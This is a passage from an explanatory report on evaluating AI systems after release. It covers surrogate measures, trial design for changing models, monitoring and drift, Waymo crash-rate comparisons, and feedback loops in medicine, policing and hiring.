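after: 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 1.7%

But perhaps complete notes used to be associated with fewer failures because careful clinicians wrote them. If the assistant fills in the notes and the care stays the same, the failure rate stays at 2.0 percent.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives the conditions under which such a prediction would be valid. Once evaluators account for a patient's surrogate and starting characteristics, whether the system was used must not help predict the outcome. The relationship between surrogate and outcome must also be the same in the old data as in the new study. An assistant that writes the notes breaks both conditions. It could also cause harm that the surrogate doesn't capture, for example by distracting clinicians from the patient.

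Technology companies face a similar problem when they run short experiments. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), the simplest approach is to use the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as an estimate of the long-run effect. The assistant in the clinic chain had a larger effect at first than after six months, so this approach would overestimate its long-run effect unless the conversion factor allowed for habituation.

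A process measure is a more trustworthy surrogate for an outcome when earlier trials have shown that changing the measure changes the outcome, and when the system changes it in the same way those trials did. For example, how soon patients who really have sepsis receive antibiotics is a better surrogate than how many alerts staff acknowledge.

### When the model changes before the results arrive

Agweyu and colleagues tested a May 2025 release of GPT-4o and published in June 2026. They call their result a "temporal benchmark" because newer models will probably do better. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, go further and argue that conventional trials are ill-suited to clinical AI because a trial usually takes a year or more, and by then the model may be out of date.

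Publishing a trial can take longer than running it. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients in under three months and followed each for two weeks, but published more than eleven months after the last patient joined. Preparing the analysis in advance and releasing results early would have cut the delay more than a different design could. The objection that trials take too long is much harder to answer for outcomes that take years to appear, such as cancer deaths.

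One remedy is the adaptive platform trial, a standing trial that can add and drop treatments under a single set of rules. Fosset and colleagues suggest treating each model version as an arm, so that a new version can join and an old one retire without a new trial. This saves set-up time, but every comparison still needs enough patients. If the clinic chain sees 5,000 patients a month in each arm, it needs about four months to reach 20,500, so a version that lasts three months would be retired before its result was ready. Unvalidated updates during a trial may also put patients at risk, as *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* notes.

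After a system goes into general use, continuous randomisation would still withhold it from a small, randomly chosen group, so that the organisation could see whether the benefit lasts as models and habits change. Unequal groups require a larger sample, though. If the clinic chain withheld the system from a tenth of patients instead of half, it would need about 127,000 patients in total rather than 41,000, even if each clinician still contributed only 91. The method therefore suits a national health service or a popular app better than a chain of clinics. Withholding the system also becomes hard to defend once the benefit is clear.

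Evaluators could also test the workflow instead of a particular model version. The treatment would then be giving clinicians an assistant that the supplier keeps up to date, which is what most organisations buy. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends the opposite, fixing the model version so that it is clear what the trial tested. Fixing the version gives a clearer result, but that version may soon be withdrawn, whereas the regularly updated product will still be on sale.

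The second is usually more useful to a buyer, provided the evaluators record every update, but it does not guarantee that the next version will work. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) states that a successful trial supports the combination of "model, clinicians, and workflow actually tested", and that extending the result takes further evidence. A silent trial of each new version could supply some of that evidence.

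Evaluators of risk scores may be able to reuse old data. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the results of patients whom both the old and the new model flag, and recruiting mainly patients whom only the new one flags. In simulated trials of breast cancer screening, this cut recruitment by 46.6 percent and saved over $2.8 million.

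The saving depends on how much the two models agree. Of the 5 percent of patients that a new model ranked highest, the old model also flagged between 2.5 percent, for two mammogram models trained to predict different things, and 64.8 percent, for two sepsis models. Patients, treatment and clinicians' willingness to follow the model must also be similar in both trials. The method has no obvious equivalent for chatbots, whose answers rarely match word for word.

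The cost of a trial is a weaker objection when spending on the programme is large. BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS* describes a £10 billion programme in which much of the gain is expected to come from AI tools, and contrasts the evidence behind it with the randomised trials expected for new medicines. A health service spending that much can afford to randomise the order in which its clinics get the tools. A single clinic cannot run a trial of 41,000 patients, so it would do better to look for trials in similar clinics and check that its own staff use the system in the same way.

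## How is a system monitored after release?

Organisations monitor a released system by tracking its inputs, its outputs and how people use it, by collecting reports of harm and, where they can, by following what happens to the people affected. A count of harmful incidents is hard to interpret unless evaluators also know how often people used the system and how often the same harm happens without it. Driverless cars are unusually well documented because one operator, Waymo, publishes its mileage. Its cars have had far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

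### Six kinds of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is an overview of the field that NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, and it distinguishes six kinds of monitoring. The table below applies them to the alert on the two surgical wards.

| Kind | What it tracks | On the surgical wards |
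|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of deteriorating patients who set off an alert |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Delay between a reading and its score, and hours of downtime |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often nurses dismiss an alert without seeing the patient |
| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Attempts to alter readings or reach patient records |
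| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Whether the hospital keeps the records its policy requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Features of the system with wide effects on people | Whether alerts work equally well for all groups of patients |

Despite the name of the last category, AI 800-4 covers only the system and the components around it, not societal indicators, broad economic trends or the spread of AI models. A hospital could do all six kinds of monitoring and still not learn whether new nurses across the country are getting worse at spotting a patient whose condition is deteriorating.

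Participants' most basic complaint was the lack of trusted standards. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said. Another wanted to know what to do after finding an anomaly. Developers also may not know how customers use their models, and customers may not know when a developer has changed a model. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download can no longer withdraw it or easily track its use. Monitoring also costs money, and companies have little incentive to publish what they find.

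Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature excerpts, while security was more prominent in the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because the comments come from workshop notes and the papers came from experts' suggestions and from following citations. The comments show which problems practitioners worry about, but they don't measure how common those problems are.

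### When a system's inputs drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to outcomes. A common measure of change in the inputs is the population stability index, which credit analysts have long used to check whether new loan applicants resemble earlier ones:

index = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

Here q is a group's share of cases when the organisation tested the system, p is its share now, and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. Suppose patients over 80 grow from 20 to 40 percent of those on the surgical wards, so that everyone else shrinks from 80 to 60 percent:

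(0.40 − 0.20) ln(0.40/0.20) + (0.60 − 0.80) ln(0.60/0.80) ≈ 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20

If nothing had changed, the index would be zero. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 indicate stability and values above 0.25 indicate a major shift, so 0.20 would justify a closer look.

The index does not measure whether outcomes have become worse, so it can be 0.20 whether or not the alert's overall catch rate has fallen. If the alert catches 80 percent of deteriorations in both age groups, the change in patients does not affect the overall rate. If it instead catches 60 percent among patients over 80 and 85 percent among the rest, and the older group's share of all deteriorations also grows from 20 to 40 percent, the overall rate falls from 80 to 75 percent.

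The index can also miss a real problem. For example, surgeons might adopt a technique whose complications develop without early changes in pulse or breathing. The alert would then miss more deteriorations, but the index for age would stay the same because the mix of patients hadn't changed.

Small samples create false alarms. If evaluators divide patients into ten groups and compare 100 patients from last year with 100 from this year, random variation alone produces an average index of about 0.18. In a small ward, evaluators should use fewer groups or wait for more patients before concluding that anything has drifted.

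A more direct check is to compare the system's predictions with what happened. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who warn that data on outcomes is often late, expensive or missing. A hospital learns within days whether a patient deteriorated, while the operator of a chatbot may never learn whether its advice was right. Even good outcome data can mislead once hospital staff act on a system's alerts and prevent some of the deteriorations it predicted.

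Health care has little tested guidance on monitoring AI systems after release. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviewed the literature and found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The review found only one guideline, which gave limited advice on which measures and statistical methods to use. Most sources relied on traditional measures such as the AUC and gave few reasons for choosing them.

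### What conversation logs leave out

Chatbot conversations are a detailed record of how people use a system, but reading them invades people's privacy. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to analyse conversations with its Claude models in bulk. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic and the task. Software groups conversations with similar features, and the model describes each group, leaving out details that could identify people. Clio removes groups below a minimum size before an analyst sees the results. Anthropic has since used this approach in its Economic Index reports, which match conversations to a US government list of work tasks to show what kinds of work people use Claude for.

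Clio's developers, whom Rao and colleagues quote, acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. If a tool shows only groups of at least 1,000 users, for example, a dangerous pattern that affects 300 people may never appear. The developers also warn that Clio cannot show for certain what a user intended, that its findings may not apply to other companies' systems, and that chat data do not reveal the full effects on society.

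Conversation logs miss much of what matters because it happens after the conversation ends. A log may show that someone asked for a job application letter and thanked the chatbot, but not whether they rewrote the letter, sent it or got the job. In Bean and colleagues' experiment on medical advice, an analyst with only the logs would have seen the models' correct suggestions without learning how often participants left them out of their final answers.

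Logs can also mislead readers about trends in use. If schoolwork accounts for 100 of 1,000 conversations one month and 150 of 2,000 the next, its share falls from 10 to 7.5 percent even though the number of such conversations has grown by half. An employer's logs omit staff who use a chatbot through a personal account, and people who give up on a system disappear from the data.

Evaluators could fill some of these gaps by asking a random sample of users, a few weeks later, what they did with the answers. Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute because, as one workshop participant warned, people ignore them or only unhappy users respond. Even a good survey would need a comparison group to show whether the job applicant would have got the job anyway.

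### Incident reports and the missing denominator

Several public databases collect reports of harm involving AI, including the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. According to work that Rao and colleagues cite, each uses its own criteria, so their totals are not directly comparable. Any total also mixes three quantities:

number of reports = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

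You can't tell from the number of reports alone whether an app has become more dangerous. Suppose reports doubled from 100 to 200 in a year. If people used the app four times as much and reported the same share of harms, each use became half as risky. If use stayed the same but a news story made people twice as likely to report a problem, the risk did not change.

Many harms never reach an incident database, because people may not know that they can report a problem or may find it too much trouble, and companies gain little from publicising their failures. A workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic cases. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may be invisible to each of them. A rejected applicant in the railway example could not know that the ranking had overlooked good controllers.

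Incident reports are valuable for discovering how a system can fail, since a single report is enough to reveal a new fault, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often the system fails.

### Crashes per mile

Calculating a crash rate for driverless cars requires a denominator, such as the distance they drive. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Companies do not have to report how far the vehicles drive, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. Waymo publishes suitable mileage figures voluntarily, but Cruise had not done so when IIHS researchers studied its crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) identified 41 crashes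 of driverless Cruise cars that were serious enough to compare with human ones, but could not calculate a crash rate without those figures.

Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Teoh and colleagues compared them with all human drivers in the same urban areas, who drove about 222 billion miles. They excluded motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

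| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75% lower) |
| Single-vehicle | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower (60% to 94% lower) |
| Running into the car in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |
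| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |

The overall difference is much too large to be due to chance. The last row reflects only three Waymo crashes and is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Results for single cities can be just as uncertain. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 3 percent higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes, and a third would have put Waymo's rate there about 55 percent above the human rate.

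Waymo's own, more recent figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95 percent less frequent. The rate of 0.67 is based on about 182 crashes, so random variation alone would give it a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78.

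Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. According to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*, the biggest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96 percent less frequent than in the human benchmark (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent).

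### Is the comparison with human drivers fair?

The most important decision is which crashes to count. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. But people do not report roughly half of all crashes to the police, including a third of those with injuries. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes involving various operators and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 percent of them to the police.

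Their data show how much depends on that judgement:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported driverless crash | 372 | 7.4 | About 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | About 88% lower |

The first row is not a fair comparison because it sets minor bumps against crashes that people reported to the police. Even so, anyone who simply divided the federal crash count by Waymo's mileage would get that result. The researchers were cautious in including the "maybe" cases. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68 percent of the "yes" cases, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 16 percent of the rest.

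But the operators write these descriptions. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) used a language model to classify crashes from the same federal data. The recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way from the descriptions. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to study the more serious rear-end crashes. In these crashes, automated cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times that one ran into them, while the ratio for human drivers is one to one. This supports the pattern Teoh and colleagues found. Jang's method needs no mileage data and can include every operator, but it compares only the mix of crashes, so it cannot show whether automated cars or human drivers crash less often.

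Injury rates have a further problem, because a driverless car may have nobody in it to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty. In the driverless crashes that Jang analysed, from several operators, 28.1 percent caused an injury, compared with 65.6 percent of human crashes. Among automated cars with someone inside, the figure was 43.8 percent. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the gap:

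(43.8 − 28.1) ÷ (65.6 − 28.1) ≈ 0.42

This gap concerns how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in a crash, inside or outside its car, and that crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82 percent. Airbags in its cars work even when the car is empty, so empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the benefit.

The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes, which would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and busy streets have more crashes. This weighting probably explains much of the remaining difference, although the two comparisons also cover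 different years. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, but a reader who sees only "90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco" cannot tell how much of that figure depends on it.

Both comparisons include all human drivers, even drunk and distracted ones, so they show how Waymo's cars compare with current driving, not with what a careful person could achieve. Newer human-driven cars are a tougher comparison because they have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles. Compared with the newest vehicles, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent. Professional drivers do the work closest to Waymo's, but evaluators have less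 data on them. Waymo says no public source gives these drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

Researchers still cannot adjust for some differences. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes, but nobody has mileage figures broken down by speed limit. Even so, police reports, insurance claims and airbag data all indicate that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver in these cities, so that conclusion is well supported. It does not extend to other operators or to places with snow.

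Crashes per mile also don't account for how many miles people travel. Waymo argues that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80 percent for its service to increase the number of crashes. Whether crashes increase also depends on which trips its cars replace. Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.67, against 3.77 for human drivers, so its cars could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey adds to road crashes, however safe the car is.

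### When nobody has died yet

Deaths are too rare for these methods. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, but this does not mean that the risk was zero. If each mile has a small probability r of a fatal crash, the probability of none in n miles is:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

This falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. With no events in n trials, the upper limit on the true rate is therefore about 3/n at the usual 95 percent confidence level. (The same rule explains why it took about 300 field testers without a dangerous answer to bring the limit down to 1 percent.) For Waymo, the limit is:

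3 ÷ 50 million miles = 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles

Human drivers in the study had 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. A record of no fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove was therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from far below the human rate to 2.7 times as high. The cars would have needed to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to rule out a rate as high as that of human drivers.

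Waymo has since driven twice that distance, but the rule applies only if there have been no fatal crashes. The company considers its mileage too small for a reliable comparison of death rates, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries instead of publishing a separate rate. The combined measure is informative, but deaths alone may not fall by the same 95 percent.

Rare events also make it hard to judge a software update quickly. Waymo pools results from many software versions. At their present rate, its cars would have three or four injury crashes in 5 million miles. An update that doubled the risk would raise that to about seven, but seven or more would happen by chance about one time in 20 even if the risk hadn't changed. A company that wants to spot a bad update sooner has to watch for more frequent warning signs, such as hard braking or near misses, and show separately that these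 signs predict injuries.

### Do organisations monitor at all?

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. This suggests that researchers rarely treat such oversight as part of the work they should describe. It does not prove that oversight stops, because the sample is small and hospitals may do more than they publish.

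The available guidance may contribute to the problem. *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations* examined 77 frameworks for hospitals and found that most were hard to apply and lacked key elements, such as an oversight mechanism.

Evidence about outcomes is even scarcer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for studies of every AI device that US regulators had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 3 had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search covered trials and publications, so these figures would not include hospitals' internal monitoring.

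Bad results do not always lead to action. Many organisations kept using Epic's original sepsis model for years after the Michigan study. Whatever the law requires, a hospital can make action more likely by keeping a pilot's shutdown rule, and the person responsible for it, after the pilot ends.

Most hospitals would still have too few cases to notice a problem quickly. If the two surgical wards treat 1,000 patients in three months and 20 of them deteriorate, the alert should catch about 16. It would catch 13 or fewer about one time in 11 by chance, so a single bad result is weak evidence of a fault. Fifty hospitals that pooled their results would have 1,000 deteriorations and could detect a fall in the share caught from 80 to 75 percent within the same three months. They would need to define deterioration the same way and record which version of the software each was using.

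## What happens when a system changes the world it predicts?

Once people act on a prediction, it can change the outcome. A useful alert may then look inaccurate, a harmful treatment rule may look accurate, and retraining on the new data may not correct either mistake. Researchers have proved that these things can happen, but the evidence that they happen in practice is uneven. It is strongest for pricing software, which appears to have raised prices in several markets. The evidence for runaway feedback loops in predictive policing comes mainly from simulations.

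### When a good alert looks bad

Suppose 100 of 1,000 seriously ill patients would deteriorate without extra help. An alert flags 80 of them and 120 others. Staff respond with treatment that prevents half of those 80 deteriorations. This lowers both the alert's sensitivity (the share of deteriorating patients it flags) and its precision (the share of flagged patients who deteriorate).

| | If staff ignore the alerts | If staff act on them |
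|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | 40 ÷ 60 ≈ 67% |
| Measured precision | 80 ÷ 200 = 40% | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% |

The model is the same and 40 patients are better off, yet a hospital that judged the alert by these two measures might switch it off. Retraining could also do harm, because the new records make flagged patients' risk look like 20 percent instead of 40 percent. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30 percent, the retrained model could stop flagging these patients, and the 40 deteriorations would return.

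In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They altered patients' records to look as if staff had responded to the model's predictions and prevented some of the outcomes. The more often staff responded, and the better the treatment worked, the less accurate the model appeared.

They also derived corrections. In the example above, the alert flags 20 percent of all patients. Once staff start acting on it, they prevent deterioration in 4 percent of all patients. Another 6 percent still deteriorate, including 2 percent whom the alert did not flag.

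corrected precision = 0.20 + 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.40

corrected sensitivity = 1 − 0.02 ÷ (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.80

Nobody can observe the 0.04, so Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how well the treatment works and how much more often staff give it. Their method requires data on every important difference between treated and untreated patients. Continuous randomisation, which withholds alerts from a few patients, would give a more direct estimate.

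The corrections worked in simulations, but they assume one prediction per patient, so they don't yet suit systems like Epic's, which rescore patients repeatedly. A simpler check is the share of unflagged patients who stay well, which is 780 out of 800 in both columns of the table. This share stays the same as long as the alert does not affect the care of unflagged patients, but it does not reveal false alarms.

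### Does retraining settle down?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Suppose a hospital publishes a risk θ for a group of patients, and staff take more care when θ is higher, so that the true rate of complications is:

true rate = 0.30 − 0.5θ

Before the hospital publishes any predictions, the rate is 0.30, so the first model predicts 0.30. Staff take more care, and the rate falls to 0.15. The hospital retrains the model, which now predicts 0.15, and staff relax. The rate rises to 0.225, then falls to 0.1875 after another retraining. The predictions eventually settle at 0.20, because publishing a risk of 0.20 leads to a true rate of 0.20.

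Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point. A stable model is the best predictor of the data that its own use creates, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An optimal model is one whose use leads to the smallest prediction error of all. To find it here, let p be the true rate. The average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a complication, 0 otherwise) is p − 2pθ + θ². Replacing p with 0.30 − 0.5θ gives:

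average error = 0.30 − 1.1θ + 2θ²

The error is lowest at θ = 0.275, where it is about 0.149, compared with 0.160 at the stable point. The optimal model overstates the risk, since the true rate is then only 0.1625. Its error is still smaller because its warning makes complications rarer, and rare events are easier to predict.

"Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and neither point is best for patients. In this example, publishing a risk of 0.60 would prevent every complication, although the prediction would be badly wrong and staff would presumably stop believing it.

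Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The slope of the error function must change at a rate of at least γ as the model changes, and β limits how fast that slope can change when the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β both equal 2, so γ/β is 1. In the example, ε is 0.5, and each round of retraining halves the distance to 0.20. If staff responded twice as strongly, making the true rate 0.30 − θ, the predictions would alternate between 0.30 and 0 forever.

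Convergence does not show that a model is good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the point with the largest error, even when retraining reliably leads there.

These proofs describe what follows if people respond in a given way. To test retraining, Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but simulated how applicants would change their behaviour to get a better score. Their theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same response, but the response would change if staff gradually learned to ignore the model. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), the effects of a feedback loop may become visible only after a system has been in use for a while, so a short pilot could miss them.

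### Self-fulfilling predictions in medicine

When an alert warns of a bad outcome for a patient, staff can prevent that outcome by helping the patient or make the prediction come true by withholding treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to spare patients with end-stage cancer unnecessary radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these are the patients whom radiotherapy helps, so the hospital now treats the wrong group.

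The table gives invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind. The last row shows the model's AUC, the ranking measure used for the sepsis models.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour: alive after six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour: alive after six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the difference between the groups has grown. An evaluator who checked only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than before.

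Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting. The model divides patients into two groups, the hospital used to treat either everyone or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same. In that setting, the meaning of a change in the AUC depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
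|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer example is in the first row. The successful alert is closest to the last row, where a falling AUC is good news.

Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, would have revealed the problem in the cancer example. The model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive six months, but only 20 percent did. Perfect calibration should not be the goal, however, because Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes, and so was useless for their decisions.

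Real cases are hard to identify because nobody sees what would have happened if the withheld treatment had been given. Doctors have long faced this problem with patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, although their predictions come from clinical tests, not AI. Most deaths among these patients follow a decision to withdraw life support because the prognosis is poor, so a wrong prognosis can look right. A prognosis can be wrong after severe brain injury in general. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* cites a study in which 14.5 percent of patients who arrived with the lowest possible coma score had a favourable outcome six months later.

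*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. Single tests were sometimes wrong. In the first week, 5 of the 29 patients who later had a good outcome lacked normal eye reflexes, which is a bad sign. If doctors had withdrawn treatment for that reason, the patients' deaths would have made the wrong predictions look correct.

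Combined tests did much better. No patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome. But only 33 patients had good outcomes, so the true error rate among such patients could still be around 9 percent. The 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support early had test results at least as bad as those of patients with poor outcomes. This makes it less likely that withdrawal is the main reason the tests appear accurate, but does not rule it out.

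### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where officers should patrol. If officers then record the crimes they find, their patrols help determine the next predictions. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of coloured balls:

1. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in district A, and black balls for crimes recorded in district B.
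2. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the only officer to that district.
3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols depends on luck and on which balls were in the urn at the start. If an officer finds crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, B eventually gets all the patrols.

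The reason is that B's advantage counts twice. In proportion to crime, B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4 percent. Suppose the urn already has that share of black balls. B then gets more visits and also yields more crime per visit, so its share of the new balls is:

(0.524 × 0.11) ÷ (0.524 × 0.11 + 0.476 × 0.10) ≈ 0.548

This pushes B's share above 52.4 percent, which brings still more visits.

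Ensign and colleagues then simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. The busier district should have received 56.7 percent of patrols but ended up with all of them. When the simulation also included crimes reported by residents, the error shrank but did not disappear. The researchers removed it by discarding some of the crimes officers found. If 90 percent of patrols go to one district, the software discards 90 percent of the crimes officers discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) also found that patrols became more concentrated over about a year in a simulation of Baltimore.

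The proof of the urn result depends on strong assumptions: officers find crime at its true rate, their presence does not deter any, and, in the basic version, every record comes from a patrol. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime records are noisy and skewed, so their correction might fail too.

In a Los Angeles trial between 2011 and 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps of small areas to patrol. Each day, a random draw decided whether the map came from an algorithm or a human analyst. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts'. But the algorithm's areas also had more crime, arrests per crime were no higher, and total arrests in the divisions did not rise. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did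 not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.

This does not refute the simulations, because the Los Angeles algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Victims report most of these crimes, so extra arrests did not feed directly into the next map. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop. It alternated between algorithm and analyst from day to day, so any distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected both. Two of the three researchers had also helped develop the algorithm, as shown by the author list of *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015).

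Patrols may even lower later predictions. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by 7.4 percent at the average patrol level when officers used the algorithm's maps. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) also found that patrols sent by an algorithm reduced serious property crime in a large urban jurisdiction. If patrols prevent burglaries that victims would have reported, the records show less crime in that area and the next prediction falls. A police force that trains its software on drug arrests therefore has much more reason to worry about runaway feedback than one that uses reported burglaries.

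### When many employers use one model

Some effects can be seen only by studying several institutions together. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will reject 0.1 percent of the good applicants who apply to all of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they use the same model and the same information, all three will reject 10 percent. Each employer's error rate is the same either way, so an evaluator who studied them one at a time would miss the difference.

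*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software scored job applicants on how they played online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the software did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications, which usually meant rejection. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none. If the four decisions had been independent and made at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3 percent (0.418⁴). A more careful baseline, which uses the rejection rate for each position, also predicted significantly fewer such cases than the study found.

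Employers sometimes used the same model, but few people applied to two employers that shared one. The pattern probably arose more often because pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so different models evaluated the same data.

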